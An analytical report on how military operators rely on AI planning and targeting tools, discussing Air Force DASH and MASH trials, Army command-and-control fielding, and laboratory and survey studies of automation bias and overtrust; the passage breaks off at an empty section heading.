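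Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given the operators problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and an hour to solve them. Most of the operators knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents, and many forgot or misremembered details under pressure. The software had the same documents and retained all the details. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

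The 48 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how well experienced planners do their usual work. It might be a fair estimate of how they would do in the first days of a war that forced them to use unfamiliar weapons from other services, which is the situation the Air Force says it is preparing for. The Air Force has not published the criteria for a valid plan, the number of plans its evaluators scored, or whether they knew which plans came from the software. Evaluators who knew could have unintentionally scored the software's plans too harshly or too generously.

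### What the figures leave out

The DASH figures mostly describe the software. They estimate *p* in the formula given earlier, but no published result gives *a* or *b*, the shares of right and wrong advice that officers follow.

Suppose two crews each work through 20 problems with the DASH 2 tool that was right 70 per cent of the time, and that its first choices are no better than the rest of its list. About six first choices would be wrong. If one crew approved all 20 and the other caught every mistake, the first crew would send about six missions that were likely to fail, but the Air Force could report the same speed and validity for the tool in both cases.

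The tools produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or more than 300 for each problem. At equal error rates, 30 times as many options include 30 times as many bad ones. That may do no harm, because the tools ranked their options and a battle manager might look only at the top three. In that case, the error rate among the top three would be more useful, but the Air Force has not released it.

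How often officers accept bad plans from AI tools will matter more over time. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund explains that a human "in" the loop helps create the decision, while a human "on" the loop receives recommendations that the computer has already sorted and ranked, and makes some final decisions. An officer in the second role does little except accept or reject plans, so the rate at which they accept bad ones becomes the main measure of their contribution.

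After the DASH 2 errors, Claude said that a human would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The DASH 3 result gives some reason to doubt this safeguard. If about half of the plans that operators devised themselves were invalid, the operators presumably submitted many of them without noticing the errors. They might do better with someone else's plan, since checking a plan is often easier than devising one and they would have more time for it. The trials could have settled this, but the published results only compare human-made plans with software-made ones.

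Henley's official account of DASH 3 has a section on the move from scepticism to confidence, which rests on the remarks of one participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen. Nguyen was sceptical at first, but came to trust the software more after finding that some of its plans were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation. That is a reasonable way to treat a first draft, and Nguyen evidently noticed that the drafts had flaws. However, the remark, like Major Reed's questionnaire, records an attitude reported after a session, and we cannot tell from it whether Nguyen found all the flaws.

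The Air Force may well have the missing data on how often crews chose invalid plans. The 711th Human Performance Wing, a research unit, measured operators' performance, workload and teamwork at DASH 2. If the wing recorded which plan each crew chose, and the evaluators scored that plan, a researcher could calculate the rate without another trial.

### Newer trials in 2026

The same battle lab held a larger event in November 2025, with participants from three other American services and every country in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force capstone tests AI joint integration for battle management* (2025). In May 2026 the lab combined the three DASH functions in one experiment, called MASH. Software from one company suggested what to do about a target, software from another chose the weapon, and software from a third built the full plan.

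Linking tools in this way changes what an operator has to check. If each of three tools is right nine times in ten, and none corrects another's mistakes, all three are right only about 73 per cent of the time. The operator sees a finished plan and may not know which step went wrong. At MASH, every company's software also used the same screen layout. This makes the tools easier to use, but it makes it harder for a battle manager to learn which companies' weapon choices are reliable and how much to trust each one.

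*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, as saying that a single tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the MASH tool they could complete five or six in that time. That is roughly ten minutes each, though the team had also had another week of practice by then. If the MASH software was about as quick as the earlier tools, people must have spent most of those ten minutes on something other than waiting for it, perhaps checking its plans, reading or typing. An observer who timed the team and recorded what was on the screen could have told these activities apart.

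Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the data analysis was still under way but early trends pointed to much faster decisions. The organisers also reported that the crews submitted more and better courses of action in the second week, which they credited to cooperation between operators and developers. Some of this improvement could have come from the operators gaining practice.

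Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. In *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, Henley (2026) describes the task as automating recommendations about targets and generating courses of action. New software displayed measurements during each run, so companies and operators could see immediately whether a tool had helped. The official account contains no performance figures. Ohlund said the series was moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These problems should test judgement better, but they are harder to score because evaluators may disagree about which plans are valid.

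The Army has gone further towards putting its new system, Next Generation Command and Control, into ordinary use. The software network is meant to replace the separate systems in Army headquarters. Two divisions experimented with it for more than a year, and the Army then tested it at a large event in the Mojave Desert in the summer of 2026. Within days, the Army called the system ready to scale and promised faster decisions and better communications under fire (Terrill, 2026, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*). By late September, III Armored Corps, the successor of the headquarters that fought Millennium Challenge, was receiving the basic version. It was the first unit to replace an older network with the prototype under the Army's new fielding process (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*).

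The programme is still changing while units receive it. Williams (2026) reported in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end* that Anduril, the defence company that ran the prototype work with the 4th Infantry Division, is to lead an effort to connect two divisions by the end of the year. Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* that the Army awarded contracts worth $93.6 million to nine companies in October to build applications for the system. Officers who learned in the desert how far to rely on the system will need to learn again as the applications change. Faster decisions and working radios are good reasons to field a network, but a division could have both and still have staff who accept poor recommendations from the software.

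### Favourable conditions

The DASH trials are more open than the scripted exercises described earlier, because they let software fail and Claude and Ohlund talked about the failures. But conditions in Las Vegas differed from those in a wartime headquarters. Some of the differences would make operators rely on a tool more than they would in war, and others less.

Staff at the host unit drew on more than 50 years of combined experience to write the scenarios for the July 2026 trial. But the organisers' choice of unfamiliar problems in DASH 3 affected operators' reliance on AI as well as their performance. Major General Luke Cropsey, who managed the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people can check AI when its job is narrow, because they have a good sense of what the answer should look like.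 The DASH operators often lacked that sense. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said after DASH 2 that they did not have the training to make full use of other services' equipment. An airman offered a Navy destroyer as the answer to a problem can do little except accept or ignore the suggestion. The trials may therefore overstate how much battle managers would rely on software in their everyday work, and be more accurate for a large war.

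The unclassified setting has a similar effect. It allowed companies and allies to take part without months of security checks, but the battle managers had to work with substitutes for real performance data. Someone who knows from years of service how far a particular missile flies can spot a plan that sends it too far. That knowledge was less useful in Las Vegas, because the right figure was whatever the briefing documents gave.

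Developers often sat beside the battle managers during 45-minute simulated missions at DASH 2, and directly behind them at MASH. They can explain a strange recommendation or repair a fault overnight, and operators who see developers act on their complaints may come to regard the tool as partly their own. Operators may also be reluctant to criticise the tool in front of its makers. All of this would raise both trust and reliance.

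At MASH, by contrast, the organisers asked operators to act as expert evaluators, stress-test the software's reasoning and report its limits. People ordered to look for mistakes will probably find more of them than people ordered to get aircraft to their targets by a deadline, so an acceptance rate from MASH could underestimate how often a tired crew would approve a bad plan in a real operation.

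**The best tool had cleaner data than it would get in war.** In DASH 2, companies struggled to combine different sources, and Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. He took this as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better. Before DASH 3, the company whose tool scored 97 per cent standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Nobody will do that for a headquarters whose reports arrive late and contradict one another. Operators who used that tool may have had good reason to trust it on the day, but the same trust would be excessive once the data got worse, as with the route planner and the blown bridges. Airmen who saw the DASH 2 tools fail to recognise messages could have the opposite problem and distrust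 a later version without the fault.

**Weather was mostly missing from the simulation.** Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host unit, told SIGNAL Media that including weather in DASH 3 was important, but Ohlund said it was not a primary focus. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. Claude had named weather as the sort of detail the DASH 2 tools got wrong, so the best tool's 97 per cent may partly reflect how seldom the trial tested this weakness.

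**Officials have described no jamming and no deception.** One DASH 3 problem was to investigate an unexplained electromagnetic signal, but in their public remarks on the 2025 trials officials did not mention anyone cutting or corrupting the crews' own data links. The enemy's role is also unclear. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, the host unit's director of operations, described the DASH 2 scenario as a generic fight in which aircraft cross to the enemy's side, bomb or shoot something down and leave. Later trials added rules of engagement that changed during the run, but nothing in the official descriptions suggests an opponent who studied the software and fed it decoys. Eliahu Niewood, who heads the Air Force's studies and analysis division, acknowledged the general difficulty in November 2026, saying that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" (Losey 2026,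 *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

Jamming and deception could make officers rely on the software more or less. If it has just mistaken inflatable decoys for a tank column, an officer will probably doubt its next recommendation, even if it is right. But an officer who has lost contact with every forward unit may accept the software's picture because there is no other.

The operators worked in civilian clothes in an office in downtown Las Vegas, where a bad plan put nobody in danger. The War Zone describes an earlier test by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which a fighter pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced that it would endanger them. That is at least a hint that people reject software more readily when their own lives depend on it. Battle managers usually risk other people's lives, so the DARPA case is a poor guide to what they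 would do.

The 97 per cent that officials quoted from DASH 3 was the score of the best of several tools, and the Air Force did not publish the other scores. Quoting only the best score inflates the figure even if all the tools are equally good. Suppose that seven tools each produce a valid plan 90 per cent of the time, and that evaluators score 30 plans from each. The chance that at least one tool gets 29 or more right, which is about 97 per cent, is about three in four. Chance would have much less effect if the evaluators scored hundreds of plans from each tool. In either case, a commander who trusts the published figure and later receives an average tool will expect too much of it.

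### The Army War College games

The Air Force's releases don't describe people using wrong advice, but there is such a description from a game about the Pacific held at the Army War College on 18 July 2025, within two weeks of DASH 2. The players were officers on a course for theater army staffs, the headquarters that run Army operations across a region. One team had Donovan, a planning assistant made by Scale AI, running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, explain that the organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the very start because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed.

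The team built its thinking around the plan, which looked sound but did not account for resource limits. About 30 minutes into play, the officers realised that the plan could not work, but one still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the episode delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

They present this as automation bias, and the remark closely fits the definition of deference, since the officer had contrary evidence by then. But the officer may have been explaining how the plan had got through, not arguing to keep it, and the team as a whole did catch the mistake without a developer pointing it out. It is also unclear what would have happened without the software, because staffs get attached to their own first ideas too. To attribute the delay to the software, researchers would need to compare several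 teams that received the same flawed plan, some from software and some from a colleague.

An earlier game, on 1 July, is even weaker evidence. Army strategists on a basic course had to propose a policy response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their proposal was far less aggressive than the software's first recommendation, which suggests that they were able to disagree with it. But both they and the software left out Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf think the tool failed to prompt new thinking. It would be an omission error only if the students had left Taiwan out because they relied on the software to include it. The lead facilitator said that students had been leaving Taiwan out ever since it faded from the news. These students might therefore have done the same without the software.

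Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and say it indicates how people are likely to behave without user training and better models. They also have a position to defend, since their article is mainly an argument against handing staff work to autonomous AI. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and current models are much better at keeping track of constraints, so a newer model would probably have made fewer mistakes of this kind. But officers might well be worse at catching the remaining ones, because a tool that is usually right gives them less reason to check.

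The War College game produced a vivid account of misplaced reliance, but it came from a single team, with no rate and no comparison. The Air Force's DASH trials had several teams, repeated problems and evaluators who scored the plans, which is most of what is needed to calculate a rate, but the Air Force published nothing about reliance.

### The case for quick trials

Ohlund said these trials were meant to find out whether companies could quickly supply useful tools and whether the 52-decision scheme was a sound basis for requirements. The Air Force did not set out to measure deference. By the CCRP handbook's standards, the DASH trials are discovery experiments, which are meant to let ideas fail before much is invested in them. Claude said of the DASH 2 errors that two weeks is too short to build in every check, and that a tool meant for real operations would take longer to write.

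It makes sense to improve the software first. One change to an algorithm would have removed most of one tool's errors in DASH 2, which would have helped battle managers more than any training in scepticism. A measurement of how crews treated a two-week prototype would also be out of date by the time the Air Force fielded a finished product. Deliberately planting errors, a method discussed later, might hinder developers while they were still looking for accidental ones.

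But early prototypes are useful for studying reliance because they make many mistakes. In 2025, the Air Force could have measured, at almost no cost, how often crews accepted bad plans by recording which plan each crew chose and comparing the choices with the evaluators' scores.

Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to break the models in training, so that officers see the software fail before they depend on it. This advice also fits early prototypes. The battle managers at DASH 2 got some of this experience by accident when the tools misread messages in front of them, but the crews that eventually receive the finished software will not have seen those failures.

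## Short laboratory and simulator sessions

Finished software makes fewer mistakes than the DASH prototypes did, and a crew may not see any in an afternoon. Most controlled research on how people treat automated advice comes from laboratory and simulator sessions that last about an afternoon or less. In these sessions, rare mistakes seldom turn up, attention has little time to fade, and participants usually know they are in a test.

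### How often a mistake turns up

If an officer receives 40 recommendations in a session from a tool that gets 1 per cent of them wrong, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99 to the power of 40, or 67 per cent. About two sessions in three would therefore contain no errors and provide no evidence about deference. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of a session without errors is 96 per cent.

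| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Average number of errors in 40 | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 12 | Less than one in a million |
| 3 per cent | 1.2 | 30 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.4 | 67 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.04 | 96 per cent |

One of the DASH 2 tools was wrong about 30 per cent of the time, and the best DASH 3 tool about 3 per cent. In a session of this length, that improvement would leave about a tenth as many chances to see whether a crew accepts a bad plan.

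Forty recommendations without an error are also weak evidence that the tool is reliable. A tool that was wrong 7 per cent of the time would still get 40 in a row right about one time in 20. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a session without errors rules out only error rates above about 7 per cent. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent or more would take 299 correct recommendations in a row, or about eight such sessions. Ruling out 0.1 per cent would take nearly 3,000, or 75 sessions.

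A short session also gives the officer using a tool little evidence of how often it is wrong. If one tool is wrong 1 per cent of the time and another 0.1 per cent, a session without errors is likely with either. In a headquarters that receives 500 recommendations a day, the first would make about five mistakes a day and the second about one every two days. If officers left their trials equally confident in both tools, their trust in at least one would be miscalibrated.

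These sums assume that errors fall at random, but real errors tend to cluster. Suppose a tool is wrong 20 per cent of the time in fog and never otherwise, and that one day in 20 is foggy. Its overall error rate is still 1 per cent, but a session on a randomly chosen day has a 95 per cent chance of containing no errors, rather than 67 per cent. The 7 per cent limit holds only for conditions like those in the session. An enemy who learns which conditions confuse the tool can create them.

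Rare errors by an AI tool may hardly matter in routine supply decisions, where checking every recommendation could take more work than fixing the occasional mistake. They matter more when the tool helps choose targets, and a low error rate in a trial is reassuring only if the tool is as accurate in war.

### Complacency after steady reliability

People also tend to watch a new tool closely, and may watch it less closely once it has worked for a while. Psychologists call the resulting poor monitoring "complacency."

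Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency about automation affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and they had to notice any it missed. For some participants the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

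The constant group included people whose routine was fairly unreliable, so the routine's steadiness seems to have dulled their attention more than its quality did. Being busy also mattered. When monitoring was their only task, people did it very well, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. The organisers of the Air Force's MASH trial asked operators to look for faults, which put them in much the same position. A wartime staff also has orders to write and calls to answer, so it would probably miss more faults.

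In those experiments the automated routine failed repeatedly. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, studied rarer errors by having the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Participants who had other tasks to do were less likely to notice the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than if it came in the first ten. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) used three sessions, in which people flew by hand, watched several displays and had a single failure to detect. They found that people monitored less well when the automation was more reliable.

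Later work has mostly confirmed these results. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Researchers have since found similar declines in attention among people who watch for network intrusions, supervise semi-automatic trains or control industrial processes.

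People can stop checking a system even when they are paying attention, because checking means giving up something else. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) asked people to imagine going on holiday and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. They could phone to check that the robot had fed the cat, but calling meant missing something more enjoyable, such as a jungle trip. After a run of successful feedings, people skipped the call, and then the robot failed. A staff officer who skips a check to get the next order out on time faces a similar choice, but has a stronger reason to skip it.

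The main revision is that a missed failure does not by itself show automation bias. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor industrial plants, argued in the early 2000s that researchers had been too quick to blame complacency, because nobody can watch everything and it is sensible to look less often at a machine that seldom fails. Suppose an officer has 40 plans to approve and time to check eight of them properly. If one plan is flawed and nothing distinguishes it from the others, the officer will miss it four times in five, however they choose which eight to check. To show automation bias, a researcher has to establish how much checking the situation warranted and show that the officer did less.

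Moray's objection weakens the charge against individual operators, but it doesn't make a short trial a better guide to later behaviour. Suppose an officer checks nine recommendations in ten on the first day and two in ten after six months. A one-day trial would find that the officer catches most mistakes and would miss the later decline, whether that decline is complacency or a sensible use of time. The experiments described here lasted half an hour, or a few sessions at most, so they cannot show whether checking keeps declining over months or levels off. Patriot air-defence crews, discussed in a later section, have kept watch for much longer.

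A short session can also underestimate how well experienced officers check a tool's recommendations. After six months, an officer may have learned that the tool's routes are good and its fuel estimates poor, and may check only the estimates. That officer would catch more mistakes per hour of checking than a newcomer. Whether long use produces this skill or inattention probably depends on how often the officer finds out that a recommendation was wrong.

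### Rehearsed and unexpected trouble

Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and they usually know which emergencies to expect. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well this practice prepares pilots for a surprise in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). A news release, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), linked their results to several fatal crashes in which pilots had not applied the skills they learned in training.

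The study tested 18 airline pilots on three events covered in their regular training: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each event both in the form used in training and in a less predictable form. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar form, but when the events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly.

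The researchers' explanation was that the pilots had plenty of practice in responding to emergencies but little in recognising them. When an instructor announces a stall, the pilot doesn't have to recognise it. An officer using an AI planner must likewise notice that a plan is wrong before rejecting it. If the organisers of a trial say beforehand that the tool may make mistakes that afternoon, the officers will be looking for them and will probably catch more than they would in an ordinary week. Such a trial therefore overstates how well people will cope in war.

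Casner's pilots were in a simulator, where people expect something to go wrong. In ordinary flying, many pilots go for years without an engine failure, so the real gap between how well they handle rehearsed and unexpected trouble may be wider than the study found.

The study involved only 18 people, and it is indirect evidence about AI advice because they were handling an aircraft rather than judging a recommendation. Its most useful lesson for military trials is to keep the timing and type of failure from participants, even if the organisers have to tell them that failures are possible. Withholding these details also helps in simulator training, because pilots who practise with unpredictable and varied scenarios deal better with unexpected situations afterwards.

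### A robot in a maze and a robot in smoke

A series of fire evacuation experiments, partly funded by the US Air Force and run by one team at Georgia Tech, allows a rare comparison of whether people follow a faulty robot on a screen and in a real building.

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes an on-screen experiment in which people recruited online had to find the exit from a virtual office. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. Some robots went straight to the exit. Others wandered before finding it, or led the person to a corner with no exit and stopped. Those who had used the robot in the first round then decided whether to use it again.

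In one experiment, participants could lose a one-dollar bonus if they were slow. Of the 60 whose robot had failed, 42 chose it again, and 20 of those 42 did not say they trusted it. Some were curious, and some thought that poor help was better than none. Only about half of all participants ranked money as their main motive. As with Major Reed and Major Shaw, reliance did not always match trust, and a researcher who counted only how often people used the robot would have overestimated their trust in it.

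In the other experiment the screen announced an emergency, and people "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. Of the 60 people whose robot had failed, 31 used it again, compared with 29 of the 30 whose robot had done well. Fewer people chose the robot at the start, about 70 per cent instead of 85, and many explained that they did not want to trust a machine with their life. Judging by the two virtual experiments alone, imagined danger makes people more likely to stop using a robot that has failed.

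The staged emergency produced the opposite result. The volunteers, mostly students, came to a building on the Georgia Tech campus without knowing what the study was about. A robot labelled as an emergency guide led each of them to a conference room, in some cases after first going into the wrong room and circling there twice. In the conference room, they filled in a survey and read an article. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through.

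*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 volunteers in the main comparison followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it make mistakes. Georgia Tech's own account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, gives a total of 42 volunteers because the team added small groups to test what would stop people following the robot. In some of these groups, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down, but people questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

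Thirteen people is a small sample, but the difference is too large to be chance. If each had been only as likely to follow the robot as the people in the virtual emergency (31 in 60), the chance of all 13 following it would have been about 1 in 5,000. The small sample matters more for the claim that everybody follows the robot because, by the same reasoning as for the 40 clean recommendations, 13 out of 13 is compatible with as many as a fifth of people refusing.

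The comparison doesn't establish the cause, because the situations differed in ways other than one being virtual. In the virtual version, people had time to choose before the clock started, and they read in the instructions that about half of people survived without a robot. In the building, nobody asked participants to choose, and they opened a door onto smoke and saw a brightly lit robot pointing the way. The earlier failures were also of a different kind, since the robot in the building did eventually reach the conference room.

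Wagner's slides on the whole series, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, add that the volunteers rated the staged emergency low for realism but became noticeably more confused, and that few noticed the exit sign. They said they trusted the robot, but some may have followed it because it was the most visible thing in the corridor, without judging it reliable. They would still have been relying on a faulty guide, in a way that a survey about trust would not have predicted.

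Newer evidence suggests that the difference came more from the situation than from the use of a screen. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, a 2025 preprint, reports a virtual reality replication of a physical evacuation study in which people followed a robot, read an article and then heard an alarm. Their choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot closely matched those in the real building. The robot pointed to a distant exit instead of a nearer one, but the abstract does not mention any earlier failure. The study therefore supports using virtual reality to study a first encounter with a robot, but leaves open how people respond after the robot has failed.

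People may still be less likely to respond to a virtual alarm than to a real one. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, tested 150 people individually with a fire alarm, half of them in a laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. In both, people were more likely to leave if a bystander left and less likely if the bystander ignored the alarm. But fewer people responded to the virtual alarm overall.

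People do not always follow physical robots either. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner mentions another group's trial in which a real robot persuaded only about 12 per cent of a crowd to follow it. People in a crowd can follow one another instead. Wagner argues that laboratory results may not hold in emergencies, because frightened people react without considering how well a robot has performed, and that researchers should check simulations against realistic physical experiments.

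People therefore relied on these robots more outside the laboratory than in it. Researchers who had run only the virtual mazes would have concluded that one failure drives away about half of users, and worried that people would ignore good robots. After the smoke experiment, Wagner said that the more important question might be how to stop people trusting robots too much.

Military staffs, like the maze players, work on a screen, even in war, so a simulator can reproduce a commander's planning software almost exactly. But it leaves out the surprise and haste that staffs also face in war, and these seem to have made the people in the corridor follow a guide they had reason to doubt.

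### Simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to a commander's decisions. In it, 135 people at a university played a drone operator. In each of 12 trials they saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried and how sure they were. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed. The participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

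Nobody told the participants that the robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent of the time in a second experiment, with 423 people online. After the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41.3 per cent online. They did not simply obey the robot, since they were less likely to change an answer that had been right or one that had identified a target as civilians.

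Half of the laboratory participants met a life-sized physical robot and the rest saw an animated version on a screen, and the two had the same influence. In the online experiment, a machine that gave its verdicts only in a text box changed nearly as many answers as a talking humanoid, 65.1 per cent against 67.9. This suggests that experimenters can use simulators to study this kind of advice without building a robot.

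Holbrook and colleagues call the result overtrust. It fits the definition of automation bias, but the participants had almost no way to discover how unreliable the robot was, because nobody told them whether any answer was right. In the online experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If they believed that it was right 80 per cent of the time and that they were right 72 per cent of the time, they would expect it to be right in about 61 per cent of disagreements, and changing their answer would be sensible.

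Participants could have become suspicious of the robot because it disagreed with them so often, but 12 trials were too few to make this obvious. A robot that was right 80 per cent of the time would have agreed with them in seven or eight trials on average, and the random one agreed in about six. The experiment therefore shows how much people trust an unfamiliar machine when they are unsure themselves, but much less about whether they would keep trusting it after seeing the consequences.

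AI's influence could be weaker or stronger in a real strike. Trained crews should be harder to sway because they have other sources of information, know some of what their software gets wrong, and see the target for longer than 650 milliseconds. Fatigue and fear might make them easier to sway. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task bore no resemblance to military procedures and was not particularly stressful, and they call for studies with military personnel. In both experiments, the people who changed their answers had been less confident to begin with, so the results probably apply best to a crew whose own information is very poor.

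*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, points the other way. People received advice on an ethical dilemma from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. But the evidence is what people wrote about their decisions, and someone who deferred to a machine might not say so. The subject also matters, because people may readily accept that a computer can recognise a vehicle and still doubt that it can tell right from wrong.

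### The case for simulators

The researchers who staged the smoke experiment later turned to virtual reality, which suggests that less realistic trials are also worth running. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes physical evacuation experiments as a daunting task that had left many factors unexplored. To make an emergency convincing, the researchers had needed machines to fill rooms and corridors with smoke.

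Simulators make control groups affordable. In the virtual mazes, Robinette and colleagues could assign 30 people to each kind of robot in each experiment. In the smoke experiment, they had 13 in each of the two main groups and only five or six in some of the others. Wagner says that in earlier work on the robot's design they paid virtual participants 50 cents each and physical ones ten dollars, not counting the building and staff. That work also showed that some results carry over well from simulators. *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities*, by Robinette, Wagner and Howard, compared robots that were virtual, on a remote video link or physically present, and found that people understood their signals about equally well in nearly every condition. A simulator can therefore reliably test whether officers understand a display, even if it is a poor test of whether they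 will believe it under fire.

Simulators also let researchers test many officers on the same mistake without endangering anyone. An army can show 30 officers an AI's convoy route over a broken bridge and count how many stop the convoy. It can give another 30 officers the same route from a human adviser, a comparison missing from the Army War College game.

Simulator studies can leave out the failures that people are slowest to notice. In a pilot study, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes before realising that it had failed. The team dropped this and other failures that people were slow to recognise, because they made the experiment too long. That was reasonable for a study of how people react once a robot has failed. But a military trial that did the same would remove the mistakes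 most like recommending an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, and would overstate how well people catch errors.

Sessions also need not be short, because planning software needs only a computer and a scenario. A staff college could give its students the same planning tool for a whole academic year and log which recommendations they opened, checked and approved. At 40 recommendations a week for 30 weeks, each student would see 1,200. If the tool were wrong 1 per cent of the time, about 12 of these would be mistakes, spread over months in which the student grew used to the tool. At 0.1 per cent there would be about one, so researchers studying the most accurate tools would still have to plant errors.

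## Survey experiments with volunteer cadets and officers

A survey costs less than a simulator session and can reach people who would not give a researcher an afternoon, including officers who may soon be generals. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly vary what each person sees and compare the answers. Many surveys of military personnel measure only attitudes to AI, but an experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point also recorded what they did with advice, some of it wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call their results in *What is Human in Judgment?* the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

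### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 the director of West Point's introductory course in international relations emailed 529 cadets to ask them to take a survey. Every cadet has to take the course, so the invitation reached people in all fields of study. Those who completed the survey earned a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's points. The survey was completed by 236 cadets, or 45 per cent, in a median time of 12 minutes.

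The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned immediately whether they were right. Then they judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. A careful cadet could see enough to work out the answer for the first five, but one of the three features was completely hidden in the last five.

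After each answer, the cadet usually received a second opinion from a supposed team member. The researchers randomly presented this adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. They also randomized whether the advice was right. The cadet could then keep or change the original answer. In about one round in nine, the cadet instead saw a message that the team was out of reach, and the first answer stood.

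Kahn and colleagues drew their comparison group from an earlier run of the same experiment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Kahn and colleagues used the 702 who had attended university and were no older than 25.

The cadets changed their answers less often than the young members of the public. The respective rates are 14 and 23 per cent in the study's tables but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its text, with no explanation for the difference. In both cases, the cadets' rate was roughly 60 per cent of the public's. Using the lower figures, cadets changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of opinions from a thoroughly tested adviser and 4.6 per cent of those from one still in testing. The public's rates were almost the same for both advisers (11.7 and 11.4 per cent).

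Neither group changed its answers significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. Their errors may therefore reflect openness to advice in general rather than a bias towards machines.

Kahn and colleagues measured errors using only the AI advice in the five easier rounds, where people could check the picture themselves. Cadets followed the AI to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated the rates at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

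### Which rounds to count

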